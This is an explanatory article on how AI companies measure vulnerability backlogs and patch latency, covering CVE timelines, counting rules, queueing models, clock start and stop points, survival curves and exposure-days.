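# Vulnerability backlog and patch latency metrics for AI infrastructure

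## Background: software flaws, patches and risk indicators in AI companies

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, firmware or hardware that an attacker can use. Vendors and open-source developers fix most vulnerabilities by releasing a patch, a change to the code that every organisation running the product must then install. Installing patches takes staff time and often interrupts service, and people keep finding new flaws, so any large organisation has known flaws it has not yet fixed. The number of known, unfixed flaws at a given moment is the organisation's vulnerability backlog. The time taken to fix each flaw is the patch latency, or time to patch, and companies often report the average as mean time to remediate (MTTR).

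Security teams report both numbers to executives and boards as signs of how exposed the company is. Companies that build and run AI models do the same, but they also have an unusual asset to protect, the model weights, which are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's consent and without the safeguards on the developer's own service. How much a board can learn about that danger from a backlog or an average depends on what the company counts, and therefore on how flaws are found and fixed.

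### The life of a vulnerability

Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system on most servers), became public in the spring of 2026. It allowed anyone with an ordinary account on a machine to take full control of it. The flaw came from a 2017 change meant to speed up an encryption routine, according to the security vendor SecPod. The change went into kernel version 4.14, and the flaw remained in the kernel for roughly nine years.

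The flaw was found and fixed quickly by comparison. Tenable's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)*, a question-and-answer page from a company that makes vulnerability scanners, gives the dates. Taeyang Lee of the security firm Theori, who found the flaw partly with an AI-assisted scanning tool, reported it to the kernel's security team on 23 March 2026. A patch entered the main version of the kernel on 1 April. The flaw received its CVE number on 22 April and was publicly disclosed on 29 April. According to SecPod, working attack code appeared the same day. On 1 May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities.

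A patch existed four weeks before the public knew of the flaw, but it did not help many companies. A post on the open-source security site Openwall (2026) listed fixes in versions 6.19.12 and 7.0 and warned that kernels older than 6.18 had none. Most companies get their kernel from a distributor such as Red Hat rather than from the main project, and Tenable noted that some major distributions had not yet shipped an update. "Patch release" can therefore refer to at least two dates, the main project's and the distributor's.

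The stages do not always come in this order. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) examined a set of long-delayed flaws that were disclosed an average of 756 days after the patch, with a median of 599. During that time, an attacker who reads code changes closely can work out what the patch repaired, while users have no notice that they need it. The sample consists of slow cases, so these figures do not describe open-source software in general. In six of the cases, the patch came after disclosure.

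A Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) number lets different organisations refer to the same flaw. Software suppliers, researchers, national response teams and other organisations contribute entries to the public CVE list. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), these organisations should assign a number whether or not a fix is available, so a flaw can have a CVE entry but no patch. They must publish the record within 72 hours of disclosing the number.

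The remaining stages happen inside each company that runs the software. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), from the US standards agency NIST, describes them. A company first has to know that it has the affected version, which requires a current inventory of its machines and their software, down to individual packages and libraries. Companies commonly use a scanner for this, which inspects machines and checks what it finds against lists of known flaws. The date of detection depends on how often the scanner runs and whether it can log in to a machine or only probe it from outside.

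Staff then test the patch, often on a small group of machines to catch problems early, and roll it out to the rest. Some patches take effect only after a restart. Kernel patches normally do, and restarting servers in the middle of a training run that lasts weeks is expensive. After the rollout, staff verify that each machine has the patch and that it has taken effect. Souppaya and Scarfone also advise monitoring afterwards, since someone may restore the old version from a backup or a device may return to its factory state.

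Each of these events has a date, and the measures of patching speed are differences between two of them.

| Event | Who has the date | What it starts or ends |
|---|---|---|
| Report to the vendor | The finder and the vendor | Starts the vendor's repair time |
| Patch release | The vendor, then each distributor | Ends the vendor's repair time; one possible start for time to patch |
| Public disclosure | Anyone, from the CVE record or the vendor's notice | Usual start for time to exploit; another possible start for time to patch |
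| First known attack | Catalogs and security companies | Ends time to exploit |
| First detection by a scanner | The company that owns the machine | A third possible start for time to patch |
| Working fix on the machine | The company that owns the machine | Ends time to patch |

Outsiders can see very few of the dates needed to measure patch latency. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, searched open databases for the dates of 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. They found a disclosure date for 98%, a dated patch for 15.7%, and the date of the report to the vendor for none. Many of the vulnerabilities without a dated patch do have a patch, but no record of its release date. The date on which an organisation installed a fix is not public, so a company's published time to patch depends on its own records and its own choice of starting event. A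 2015 framework that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy adapt uses "time to patch" for the interval between a vendor being told of a flaw and releasing a fix, while companies reporting on their own security mean the interval that ends with a working fix on their machines.

### Patches and mitigations

While distributors were still preparing updates for Copy Fail, administrators could use a one-line setting from the Openwall post that prevents the kernel from loading the affected module. This is a mitigation, which blocks the attack but leaves the flaw in place. Other mitigations include putting a firewall rule in front of a vulnerable service or disconnecting a machine from the network.

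Mitigations are fast, and they are sometimes the only option because a patch does not exist yet or the vendor has stopped supporting the product. But disabling a module, unlike patching it, breaks software that needs it, and the system becomes vulnerable again if an administrator later re-enables the module. Souppaya and Scarfone write that only patching, updating or upgrading can eliminate a vulnerability without removing functionality, and they advise companies to schedule a permanent fix to replace every emergency mitigation.

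Their guide confusingly uses "mitigate" both for patching a flaw and for putting a barrier in front of it. If a company reports that it "mitigated" all serious flaws within two weeks, readers need to know which it did, because a flaw behind a barrier still belongs in a backlog that counts unpatched flaws.

### One CVE, 3,000 instances

A CVE number identifies a flaw, regardless of how many machines have it. The CVE Program's rules call for one number per independently fixable flaw, and products that share the vulnerable code share the number. An instance is one vulnerability on one machine or other asset.

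Suppose a company runs 3,000 servers with the same vulnerable kernel. On the day Copy Fail becomes public, the company has one open CVE and 3,000 open instances. Two weeks later, its staff have fixed 2,940 servers. The backlog is still one when counted by CVE, but it has fallen by 98%, to 60, when counted by instance. If 400 of the servers counted as fixed have the new kernel on disk but have not restarted, they are still running the vulnerable one, and the true figure is 460.

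Neither way of counting shows whether the unpatched servers are, for example, spare test machines or the ones that store model weights. Souppaya and Scarfone likewise object to simple percentages, because a company told that 10% of its assets lack patches cannot judge the risk until it knows how important those assets are.

### The layers of AI infrastructure

A company trains, stores and serves its models on a stack of hardware, firmware and software, and every level can have vulnerabilities. The bottom level consists of accelerators, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), which do the arithmetic, and the drivers that the operating system uses to control them. Each server usually also contains a small separate computer for remote management. Its firmware lets staff restart or reinstall the server even when the operating system is down.

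Container tools package a program with everything it needs to run and keep different teams' programs separate on shared machines. Job schedulers choose which servers will run a training job and start it there. Inference servers load trained models and use them to answer requests. A gateway between applications and models checks access keys and routes each request. Experiment trackers record the settings and results of training runs, and often the location of the resulting model files.

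Much of this is ordinary software with ordinary defects. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) collects 529 vulnerabilities from 77 open-source projects for building and running large language models. It classes 81.5% of them as traditional flaws, such as missing access checks, that could occur in any program. Logging and operations tools had 124 of the vulnerabilities, training frameworks had 67, and model-serving software had 21. These counts partly reflect where researchers have looked. The collection also leaves out drivers, management firmware and job schedulers, so it covers only the upper part of the stack.

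An attacker who controls one layer may be able to reach the weights because the layers have to trust one another. An inference server must read the weights into memory to answer requests. A scheduler can run programs on the machines that hold the weights. Isolation between containers depends on the kernel they share, so a flaw like Copy Fail, which outsiders cannot exploit without an account, matters on a machine with many users. Gateways and trackers may not hold weights but may still hold passwords or keys to systems that do.

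Microsoft (2026) described three break-ins of this general kind, at a gateway, a document-retrieval platform and a workflow engine. At the gateway, the attackers collected access keys and database credentials, then used the credentials to read the database behind it. At the retrieval platform, they intercepted keys that customers entered for outside AI providers, and in the workflow engine, they gained access to the settings of neighbouring containers. In two of the three cases, they also used the victim's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

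Microsoft reported no theft of weights in any of these cases. A thief with a provider's access key can use a model, which is a much smaller loss than a copy of its weights. The cases do show that attackers already target this software, and that one compromised component can give access to others. Whether an attacker could reach a frontier developer's weights this way depends on how well that developer has separated its systems.

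### What makes a number a risk indicator

Banks and industrial firms used metrics to warn of risk long before AI companies existed. *Developing Key Risk Indicators to Strengthen Enterprise Risk Management* (Beasley, Branson and Hancock, 2010) defines a key risk indicator as a metric that gives an early signal of increasing exposure to risk, whereas a key performance indicator mostly describes past results. In the paper's example, the amount a company wrote off last quarter because customers failed to pay is a performance indicator, while the financial health of its 25 largest customers is a risk indicator because it may worsen before any of them misses a payment.

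A risk indicator needs a threshold, a level fixed in advance at which managers must act. Beasley and colleagues want the action planned in advance too. For example, a company might decide that if any server holding model weights has a known exploited flaw for more than three days, the head of security will take that server off the network. TechTarget's *What is a key risk indicator (KRI) and why is it important?* ties risk indicators to risk appetite, the amount of risk an organisation has decided to accept. A threshold puts that decision into practice.

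By this test, mean time to remediate is by default a performance indicator, because it describes repairs that staff have already finished. The backlog is closer to a risk indicator, because it describes flaws that are still open. A company can call either number a key risk indicator, but the number gives warning of a break-in only if break-ins become more likely when it rises.

### The inference and its premises

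The reasoning behind both measures is that more open flaws and slower fixes make a compromise more likely. Suppose every open instance has the same small probability *p* of leading to a break-in on any given day, independently of the others. If *n* instances are each open for *t* days, the chance of at least one break-in is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nt*), which is close to *p* × *n* × *t* while that product is small. Halving either the backlog or the time to patch then roughly halves the risk.

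Real flaws do not pose such uniform risk. Three thousand servers vulnerable for 14 days make 42,000 instance-days, and so do 42 servers vulnerable for 1,000 days, but there is no reason to expect the two to be equally dangerous. The instances are not independent either, since an attacker with a working method for one server can try it on all the identical ones. Even if the formula is wrong, the inference could still be right in direction, but only if three premises hold at least approximately.

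Vulnerability counts can be incomplete. The CVE Program's rules advise against assigning CVE numbers to flaws in products that were never publicly available, so a count of CVEs will normally miss vulnerabilities in a developer's in-house training or serving code. Records for public products are becoming less detailed. NIST (2026) announced in April that its National Vulnerability Database would no longer add details such as severity scores and product lists to every entry, after submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. It moved its unprocessed backlog from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. Souppaya and Scarfone also warn that monthly scans, and scans that do not log in to the machines, make the number of vulnerabilities look smaller than it is.

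The inference also assumes that the flaws a company counts are the ones attackers use. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's database held 418,263 CVE records, and 3,690 CVEs, less than 1%, had evidence of exploitation. The true share is surely higher, because their evidence covers only attacks that somebody noticed and published. Still, a backlog could shrink by thousands while the few dangerous flaws stayed open. Companies try to identify the dangerous flaws with CVSS, which rates technical severity from 0 to 10; EPSS, which estimates the probability of exploitation in the next 30 days; and CISA's catalog.

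Finally, patching helps only if it closes the route attackers use. It cannot stop a zero-day, a flaw that attackers exploit before a patch exists, and it does not undo a break-in that has already happened. In the gateway case that Microsoft described, the attackers copied credentials and installed their own login key. A patch applied the next day would have removed the original flaw, but the attackers would still have had the credentials and the key. This is why Microsoft advises replacing the credentials of any compromised gateway. Attackers may also not need an unpatched flaw if they can steal an employee's password or recruit someone who already has access.

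## Counting unresolved vulnerabilities

The backlog at time *t* is the number of vulnerability instances that a company has detected but not yet confirmed as fixed. If the company detects instance *i* at time *dᵢ* and confirms a working fix at time *fᵢ*, the instance is in the backlog when *dᵢ* ≤ *t* < *fᵢ*. An instance without a confirmed fix has no *fᵢ* yet, so it stays in the count.

Companies rarely report the raw count of unresolved vulnerabilities. They choose a unit to count, usually leave out the less severe flaws and sometimes the recent ones, and decide how to treat duplicates and risks they have formally accepted. A company whose two scanners list 10,000 open findings between them will usually report a different number.

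| Counting rule | Figure |
|---|---|
| All findings from both scanners | 10,000 |
| Instances, after merging findings of the same flaw on the same machine | 8,800 |
| Machines with at least one instance | 1,900 |
| Distinct CVEs | 640 |
| Instances with a CVSS score of 7.0 or more | 3,900 |
| Instances scoring 7.0 or more and open for over 30 days | 1,500 |
| The same, without accepted risks | 1,100 |

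All of these figures correctly describe the same machines on the same morning. Staff have to investigate each of the 640 CVEs once, so that count roughly indicates the research and testing ahead. They may have to restart the 1,900 machines. The number of instances comes closest to measuring exposure, but it is a poor measure of labour. Microsoft, for example, bundles its Windows fixes into cumulative updates, so one installation can close hundreds of instances.

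Sources can give different CVE counts for the same supplier's release. Microsoft publishes most of its fixes once a month, on "Patch Tuesday". For the November 2026 release, *Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch Tuesday* (Otto, 2026) gives 1,094 CVEs, while *Microsoft Breaks Another Patch Tuesday Record with 1235 Flaws* (Muncaster, 2026) gives 1,235. Muncaster calls the release a record, but by Otto's count October's was larger, at 1,413. Counts can differ because some include fixes for other suppliers' software. For September, *Microsoft September Patch Tuesday reveals 999 vulnerabilities* (Barnett, 2026) gives 974 flaws in Microsoft's own products, or 999 with the 25 fixes for other suppliers' software. Some entries also do not belong in a customer's backlog. *The July 2026 Security Update Review* (Zero Day Initiative, 2026) notes that part of July's total concerned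 online services, where customers had nothing to install.

If a backlog counts only vulnerabilities above a certain severity, its size depends on who rates them. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) examined findings from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic uses its Claude models to search open-source software for flaws. Among findings rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings.

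An age cut-off helps managers find work that has stalled. Qualys, a scanner vendor, counts instances still open at day 28. *AI to ROI Metric* (Buchanan, 2026) reports that this count rose from 31 million to 184 million. But a cut-off also hides new flaws. A flaw that becomes public today will not enter a 30-day backlog for a month, and attackers may need only a few days to exploit it.

Accepted risks are flaws that managers have decided to leave open, perhaps because a patch would break an important system. A company that drops them from its backlog should publish their number next to the total, because the flaws are still there. In *Security Stagflation*, an essay for the Center for Internet Security, Atkinson wants every such decision to have a named owner, a written account of the protections in place and an expiry date. The decision should also reopen automatically if the flaw enters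 CISA's catalog or attack code becomes public. Without rules like these, a manager could meet any backlog target by accepting more risks.

Duplicate entries inflate a vulnerability count, and removing them lowers the count even though nothing has been fixed. Zero Day Initiative's *The October 2026 Security Update Review* (2026) found an Adobe bulletin whose table had 34 rows for 33 distinct CVEs. In a much larger case, Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) reports that three of Glasswing's published totals fell in November because many reported findings turned out to be duplicates.

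### Missing machines and new scanners

A company can count vulnerabilities only on the machines it knows about. Suppose it has 3,000 servers but lists only 2,700 in its inventory, and those 2,700 have four open vulnerability instances each. It reports a backlog of 10,800. If the other 300 also have four each, the true backlog is 12,000. They probably have more, because nobody is patching them, and at 20 each the true backlog would be 16,800. If the company then loses track of another 100 listed servers, its reported backlog falls by 400 without any patching.

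At an AI company, the missing machines might be a rented GPU cluster that a research team set up for one experiment. Equifax's 2017 breach began on a system that its staff had missed. A partial remedy is to compare the inventory with lists kept for other reasons, such as cloud bills, purchase records and network logs, and to report the backlog together with the share of known machines that the scanner reached.

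The backlog also excludes undetected flaws on known machines. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), which models flaws as a queue, gives the example of a system with six vulnerabilities. Four are in the defender's patching queue, and nobody has found the other two. Attackers found one of the four before the defender did, so for a time the most dangerous flaw was not in the backlog.

A better scanner adds such flaws to the count. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, expresses the weekly arrivals in a backlog as the product of the number of hidden flaws, the size of the attack surface, the effort spent searching, the quality of scanning, any speed-up from AI, and the share of findings that need action. If scanning quality rises by half, so do arrivals, even though the number of hidden flaws has not changed. For example, if a company's machines contain 5,000 flaws and it replaces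 a scanner that detects 60% of them with one that detects 90%, its backlog rises from 3,000 to 4,500. The machines are no more vulnerable than before, and staff can now fix 1,500 flaws they did not know about. If the company runs both scanners for a few weeks, it can report the old and new measures side by side.

### The backlog as a queue

Flaws arrive in a backlog, wait and leave, so the mathematics of queues applies to it. The most useful result is Little's law:

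*L* = *λW*

Here *L* is the average number of open items, *λ* is the average arrival rate and *W* is the average time an item stays open. If 400 instances arrive each week and each stays open for three weeks, the open ones at any moment are the 1,200 that arrived in the last three weeks. The law also holds when instances stay open for different lengths of time, provided that arrivals and closures balance over the long run. *W* must be averaged over every instance, including the slow ones, because an average over only the quick repairs underestimates the backlog.

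If arrivals double to 800 a week and the team can close at most 450, the backlog grows by 350 every week. The table shows the backlog over ten weeks, assuming a four-week deadline and a team that always fixes the oldest instance first.

| Measure | Before the surge | After 5 weeks | After 10 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock (open instances) | 1,200 | 2,950 | 4,700 |
| Inflow per week | 400 | 800 | 800 |
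| Closures per week | 400 | 450 | 450 |
| Overdue share of the stock | 0% | 0% | 32% |

The overdue share is the last metric to show the problem. Any instance added when the backlog is above 1,800, or four weeks' work, will miss its deadline. The backlog passes that level before the end of the second week, but no instance becomes overdue until the sixth. Comparing inflow with closures would have revealed the problem in the first week.

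Recovery is also slow. If arrivals return to 400 a week after ten weeks, the team will close only 50 more vulnerabilities a week than arrive, so it will need 70 weeks to bring the backlog back to 1,200.

The stock is the number of vulnerability instances open now. Rising inflow means more work to come, whether from new flaws, new machines or better searching. A falling closure rate suggests that staff or maintenance time is short, although a team can keep the rate up by choosing easy repairs. The overdue share measures how much of the stock has passed the company's own deadlines, but many new findings can lower it even if nothing is repaired. If 300 of 1,200 open instances are overdue, the share is 25%, and another 1,200 arrivals cut it to 12.5%.

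### Are real backlogs overloaded?

Four papers from 2026 treat remediation as a queue or a capacity problem. *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem* (Stucke, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of overload. Stucke took 2,000 issues each from the public trackers of Apache and Mozilla, two large open-source organisations. About 94% of Apache's issues and nearly all of Mozilla's entered queues where work arrived at least as fast as staff finished it. Issues in those queues took about three times as long to resolve as issues in shrinking queues. As Little's law predicts, the number of open issues correlated with arrival rate multiplied by average time in the queue, with coefficients of 0.73 to 0.83. However, these are general bug-tracker issues, and a security team may handle confirmed vulnerabilities differently.

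In Stucke's Apache sample, the mean resolution time was 10.7 times the median because a few issues stayed open for years, so the mean is a poor guide to how long a typical issue takes. Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, found similarly long tails in the repair times of 4,410 vulnerabilities from 260 open-source projects. They proved that with such repair times, a backlog's size has a lasting effect on its later size. Their queue model closely reproduced the distribution of backlog sizes, but they fitted it separately to different periods, so the match does not show that the model can forecast.

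Etcibasi, Dobos and Koksal (2026), in *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing*, used the model in reverse to estimate a team's capacity. They inferred the number of people at work from opening and closing dates alone, with 91–96% accuracy, using open-source records and one logistics company's tickets. They object to measuring a backlog by its average number of open tickets because the average hides busy and quiet periods. For example, a backlog that averages 1,200 over a year may have spent six months at 400 and six at 2,000. Their data do not include attacks, so the method can show that a team is short of people but not how many break-ins the shortage causes.

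A team that cannot keep up can still choose what to fix first. Stucke replayed the Apache record with the same total capacity but the most severe issues at the front, and critical issues spent 227 fewer days in the queue on average. In a model, reserving capacity for critical issues also helped, but only when enough was reserved. With about 20% of capacity reserved, the estimated mean stay was 640 days, compared with the 265 days observed. It fell to 138 days with 25% reserved and 47 days with 36%. Nobody has tried these policies on the real queues, and the replay assumes that staff can switch freely between issues belonging to the same owner.

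That assumption matters because spare capacity may be in the wrong team. At Qt, another software project in Stucke's data, teams could handle 13% of critical issues with their own reserved capacity, and 98% if they could also borrow capacity from teams with related expertise. At MariaDB, borrowing made no difference because the teams that could have helped had no spare capacity.

So far, the effect of AI on these queues has only been simulated. Yun and colleagues first modeled discovery, attack and repair all becoming four times faster. The typical backlog did not change, but successful attacks rose from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time because four times as many flaws arrived. The share of flaws that ended in an attack stayed at about 41%. When discovery and attack sped up but repair did not, attacks rose to 13.23, or 66% of arriving flaws. The attack rates are illustrative, and the model gives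 every flaw equal priority.

In the same model, a flaw leaves the queue when an attacker exploits it, so the backlog can stay steady while security gets worse. In one comparison, a sharp cut in defensive effort barely changed the backlog but raised breaches from about 70 to 84 per unit of time. A real company's backlog would not shrink this way, because an exploited flaw stays open until someone fixes it.

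Faghani simulated 260 connected systems with vulnerability discovery rates up to ten times the baseline. Backlogs grew quickly once the findings that needed action exceeded repair capacity. In a network with a few heavily connected hubs and eight times the baseline discovery rate, doubling repair capacity brought the paper's risk score to 0.66, while weakening the connections between systems brought it to 0.83. Faghani's abstract claims the opposite, that segmentation can reduce risk more than faster repair in such networks. The model also assumes that a larger backlog makes a system easier to compromise, and Faghani did not calibrate that link to real incidents, so the simulation is not evidence that backlogs raise risk.

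### Finding, fixing and installing

Most of the data behind these models come from suppliers' queues, where a project learns of a flaw and writes a patch. A company that uses the software has its own queue, and each patch the supplier releases adds to it.

Project Glasswing is an example from the supplier's side. Garrity's analysis, which followed Anthropic's ledger update of 26 August 2026, gives 26,153 findings. Anthropic had marked 202 of them as fixed and another 2,096 as reported to maintainers but not fixed. The 26,153 are what Anthropic calls candidates, meaning every crash or suspected flaw its models produced before anyone checked it. Because the total includes candidates that nobody had reported to maintainers, the fixed share of under 1% does not measure the proportion of flaws that maintainers repaired. The number of fixes is also uncertain, because Anthropic's dashboard gave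 421 at the time, over twice the figure in its ledger, and Garrity could not reconcile the two.

By 2 November, Anthropic's dashboard (2026) listed 37,966 candidates, 5,087 findings reported to maintainers and 629 patched, or 1.7% of the candidates and 12% of the reported findings. On 22 May, according to a post on Openwall, it listed 1,596 reported and 97 patched. Over those 23 weeks, reports grew by about 149 a week and patches by about 23, so the backlog of unpatched reported findings rose from 1,499 to 4,458. Some of these are not real vulnerabilities, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers without an outside check. The backlog also excludes many bugs that Anthropic and its partners have confirmed but not yet had the capacity to report.

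Anthropic notes that "patched" here means the project has released a fix, which users may not have installed. Microsoft has recently been clearing its own queue quickly, with fixes for 120 CVEs in May, 570 in July and 974 in September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Shatters Patch Tuesday Record With 974 CVE Fixes in September 2026* (2026). Otto gives 1,413 for October and 1,094 for November. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the year's total passed 5,100 in November, and that Microsoft was fixing about 100 a month a year earlier. Microsoft credits AI with helping to find and fix the vulnerabilities.

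Microsoft's *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* (2026), published in May, told customers to expect large releases for some time and said that every update makes them safer, though an update does so only once they install it. In July, Microsoft acknowledged that many organisations first have to test updates and plan the order of installation. Krebs's October article, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026), reports security experts' warnings that releases of this size are straining corporate teams.

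A company should count vulnerabilities that have no patch separately from those with a patch it has not installed, because only the second count reflects its own delay. Growth in the first count reflects the supplier's delay, and until the supplier releases a patch, the company's staff can only apply a mitigation, remove the product or wait.

### Does a rising count mean rising risk?

The Linux flaw Copy Fail was in almost nobody's backlog the day before it became public, although servers were just as vulnerable then as they were the day after. Much of the backlog growth in 2026 may likewise come from AI tools finding old flaws that were previously unknown.

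The evidence on attacks supports this reading. Chris Goettl of the software company Ivanti told Krebs on Security that suppliers and researchers had registered about 95,000 CVEs in 2026 by November, while CISA had added 217 to its catalog. Satnam Narang of Tenable told CyberScoop (2026) that AI-assisted discovery "is creating larger haystacks, but it isn't finding more needles". Atkinson cites a mid-year analysis by FIRST, an association of security response teams, which found that only about 7% of the year's CVEs were in CISA's catalog or had an EPSS score above 10%. The number that needed prompt patching had stayed almost flat. FIRST also attributed part of the rise to older flaws that had only recently received CVE numbers. But it expected about 66,000 CVEs in all of 2026, far fewer than had been registered by November, so its finding may not hold for the second half of the year.

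CISA's catalog also covers only attacks that somebody has noticed, and the type of attack may be changing. Microsoft knew of attacks on just one of the flaws it fixed in November. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, quoted by Otto, warned against taking this as a sign of less exploitation overall. Childs thinks AI is better at working out a flaw from its patch than at finding new flaws in closed-source software. If so, each release puts customers who delay installing it in more danger. A rise in patches that are available but not installed would then be a worse sign than a rise in flaws known only to their finders.

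A larger count can also do harm indirectly. In Faghani's model, staff sort findings less accurately when too many arrive at once, so dangerous flaws wait behind harmless ones. This effect is plausible and consistent with Verizon's 2026 report of more critical flaws and slower repairs, but Faghani assumed it rather than measuring it.

To tell whether a higher count reflects better searching or greater exposure, a company can count the same machines with the same scanner and cut-offs as a year ago. It also needs to separate flaws in code it was already running from flaws that came with new software. If the total has doubled and nearly all the increase comes from a new scanner or from code it was already running, the company has mostly learned about exposure it already had. Its exposure has grown if the count from the unchanged search has risen because the company is taking longer to install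 patches.

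## Measuring time to patch

Whether a company is taking longer to install patches depends on when it starts and stops the clock. For example, the Linux flaw Copy Fail became public on 29 April 2026. Suppose a company's scanner first detects it on 4 May, and the company's Linux distributor ships an update on 8 May. Staff close the ticket for one server on 11 May, when they schedule the update. The update installs on 13 May, the server restarts on 20 May, and a scan confirms the fix on 22 May. The company's last server gets the fix on 30 June.

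| Days from | Ticket closed | Patch installed | Server restarted | Fix verified | Last server fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch in the main kernel (1 April) | 40 | 42 | 49 | 51 | 90 |
| Public disclosure (29 April) | 12 | 14 | 21 | 23 | 62 |
| CISA listing (1 May) | 10 | 12 | 19 | 21 | 60 |
| First detection (4 May) | 7 | 9 | 16 | 18 | 57 |
| Distributor's patch (8 May) | 3 | 5 | 12 | 14 | 53 |

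The company could report anything from 3 to 90 days without getting a single date wrong.

### When to start the clock

Disclosure is the natural starting point for measuring public exposure, because anyone can look for unpatched machines from that day on. But a time counted from disclosure includes any wait for the distributor to release a patch, which was nine days in the example. Counting from the distributor's release excludes that wait and gives the fairest measure of the staff's own speed, but it leaves out every flaw that has no patch yet.

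Counting from CISA's listing measures how quickly a company responds to a public warning that attackers are using a flaw, but leaves out whatever happened before the warning. *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (Qualys, 2026), which analyses data from Qualys' own scanners, counts any fix made before the listing as taking zero days, even if the machine had been vulnerable for months.

The date of detection is a convenient starting point because scanners record it automatically. But a company that scans less often can report a shorter time to patch because it detects flaws later. If two companies patch the same flaw on the same day, and one scans daily and the other monthly, the one that scans monthly may report a time to patch that is weeks shorter. Qualys also points out that a flaw can appear in scan results before the people responsible for the machine have looked at them.

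Qualys proposes another measure, the Average Window of Exposure, which counts from when attackers first have a working attack. For a flaw in the file-compression program WinRAR, attack code circulated 110 days before disclosure, and the average organisation took another 137 days to fix the flaw, so the window was 247 days. This measure comes closer to the real period of danger. However, no company could have shortened the first 110 days by patching faster, and investigators can establish the starting date only afterwards, if at all.

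### When to stop it

A closed ticket shows that somebody finished a task in the ticketing system. *Mean Time to Remediate Is Not a Fielding Model* (Omelchenko, 2026) warns that a ticket may close before the fix reaches the machines, and that managers may approve an emergency change that staff have not deployed. An installed patch is better evidence, but the server in the example stayed vulnerable for seven days after installation, until it restarted.

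Verification is the safest endpoint for measuring time to patch, but it adds the wait for the next scan to the total. A company that scans monthly may record a fix weeks after it took effect. It could avoid this by recording the restart date as the end of the repair, but only after a scan confirms that the repair worked.

Measuring until the last instance is patched shows how long the company had at least one vulnerable machine, which may be all an attacker needs. But a single forgotten server can stretch the result to a year, even if the company patched the other 99% quickly. This measure also tends to make large companies look slow. If each instance independently has a 90% chance of being fixed within 30 days, a company with 20 instances has only a 12% chance of fixing them all in that time. Real repairs are not independent, since staff usually patch identical servers together, but a company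 with more machines is still more likely to have one patched late.

Companies also need a rule for counting flaws that come back, for example when staff restore a server from an old backup. If the scanner opens a new record each time, a flaw that staff fix three times on the same server counts as three quick repairs.

### Ten instances

Suppose a scanner detects ten instances on the same day. Staff close six of them after 2, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 10 days. The other four are still open on day 60.

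Mean time to remediate usually covers only closed instances, so it is (2 + 3 + 5 + 7 + 9 + 10) / 6 = 6 days. The median of the closed instances is also 6 days. Neither figure would change if the four open instances stayed open for five years.

If staff close those four on day 61, the mean time to remediate rises to (36 + 4 × 61) / 10 = 28 days, more than four times its previous value, even though the company is now safer. A manager whose bonus depends on a low mean therefore has an incentive to leave old flaws open.

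Statisticians call the four open instances censored, which means that observation ended before they were closed. On day 60, we know only that each will take more than 60 days to close. Leaving them out biases the average towards quick repairs, because slow repairs are the most likely to be unfinished on the reporting date. Entering 60 days for each would also be wrong, because 60 is only a lower limit.

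A survival curve uses what is known about every instance. At each age, it gives the share that is still open:

| Age in days | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share still open | 100% | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 40% |

The survival median is the age at which the share of instances still open first falls to half, which here is day 9. It will stay at 9 whatever happens to the last four instances. If staff had closed only four of the ten, the survival median would not exist yet, but the median of the closed instances would still look valid.

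In practice, a company detects flaws on different days, so it has watched some of them for longer than others. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, the standard method for such data, deals with this by looking at each closing age only at the instances that the company has watched for that long:

*S*(*t*) = ∏ (1 − *dᵢ*/*nᵢ*), multiplied over all closing ages *tᵢ* ≤ *t*

Here *S*(*t*) is the share still open at age *t*, *dᵢ* is the number of instances that close at age *tᵢ*, and *nᵢ* is the number open and under observation just before then. Suppose two of the four open instances are only eight days old. The share is unchanged up to day 7, with 60% open. On day 9, one of the four instances still under observation closes, so the share falls to 60% × 3/4 = 45%. On day 10, one of the remaining three closes, and the share falls to 30%. Dropping the two young instances would have given 25%, and assuming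 they were still open at day 10 would have given 40%.

The method assumes that new instances will close at about the same pace as older ones did. That is a poor assumption if the team has recently become overloaded.

### Exposure-days

Adding up the days each instance has been open gives the company's accumulated vulnerable time in exposure-days, which the median of 9 days does not show. The six closed instances contribute 36 exposure-days and the four open ones contribute 4 × 60 = 240, for a total of 276. The open instances account for 87% of the exposure, but the mean over closed instances leaves them out. When staff close them on day 61, the total stops growing at 280.

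Qualys calls this total Risk Mass. It equals the number of instances multiplied by the area under their survival curve, or 10 × 27.6 days in the example. Qualys applies it to Follina, a flaw in a Microsoft diagnostic tool that attackers could trigger with a Word document. The average affected organisation had about 400 vulnerable machines. Attackers were using the flaw 30 days before disclosure, so about 12,000 exposure-days had accumulated before staff could install a patch. Another 6,200 accumulated in the 23 days after disclosure, and about 14,600 after that, as staff slowly patched the remaining machines.

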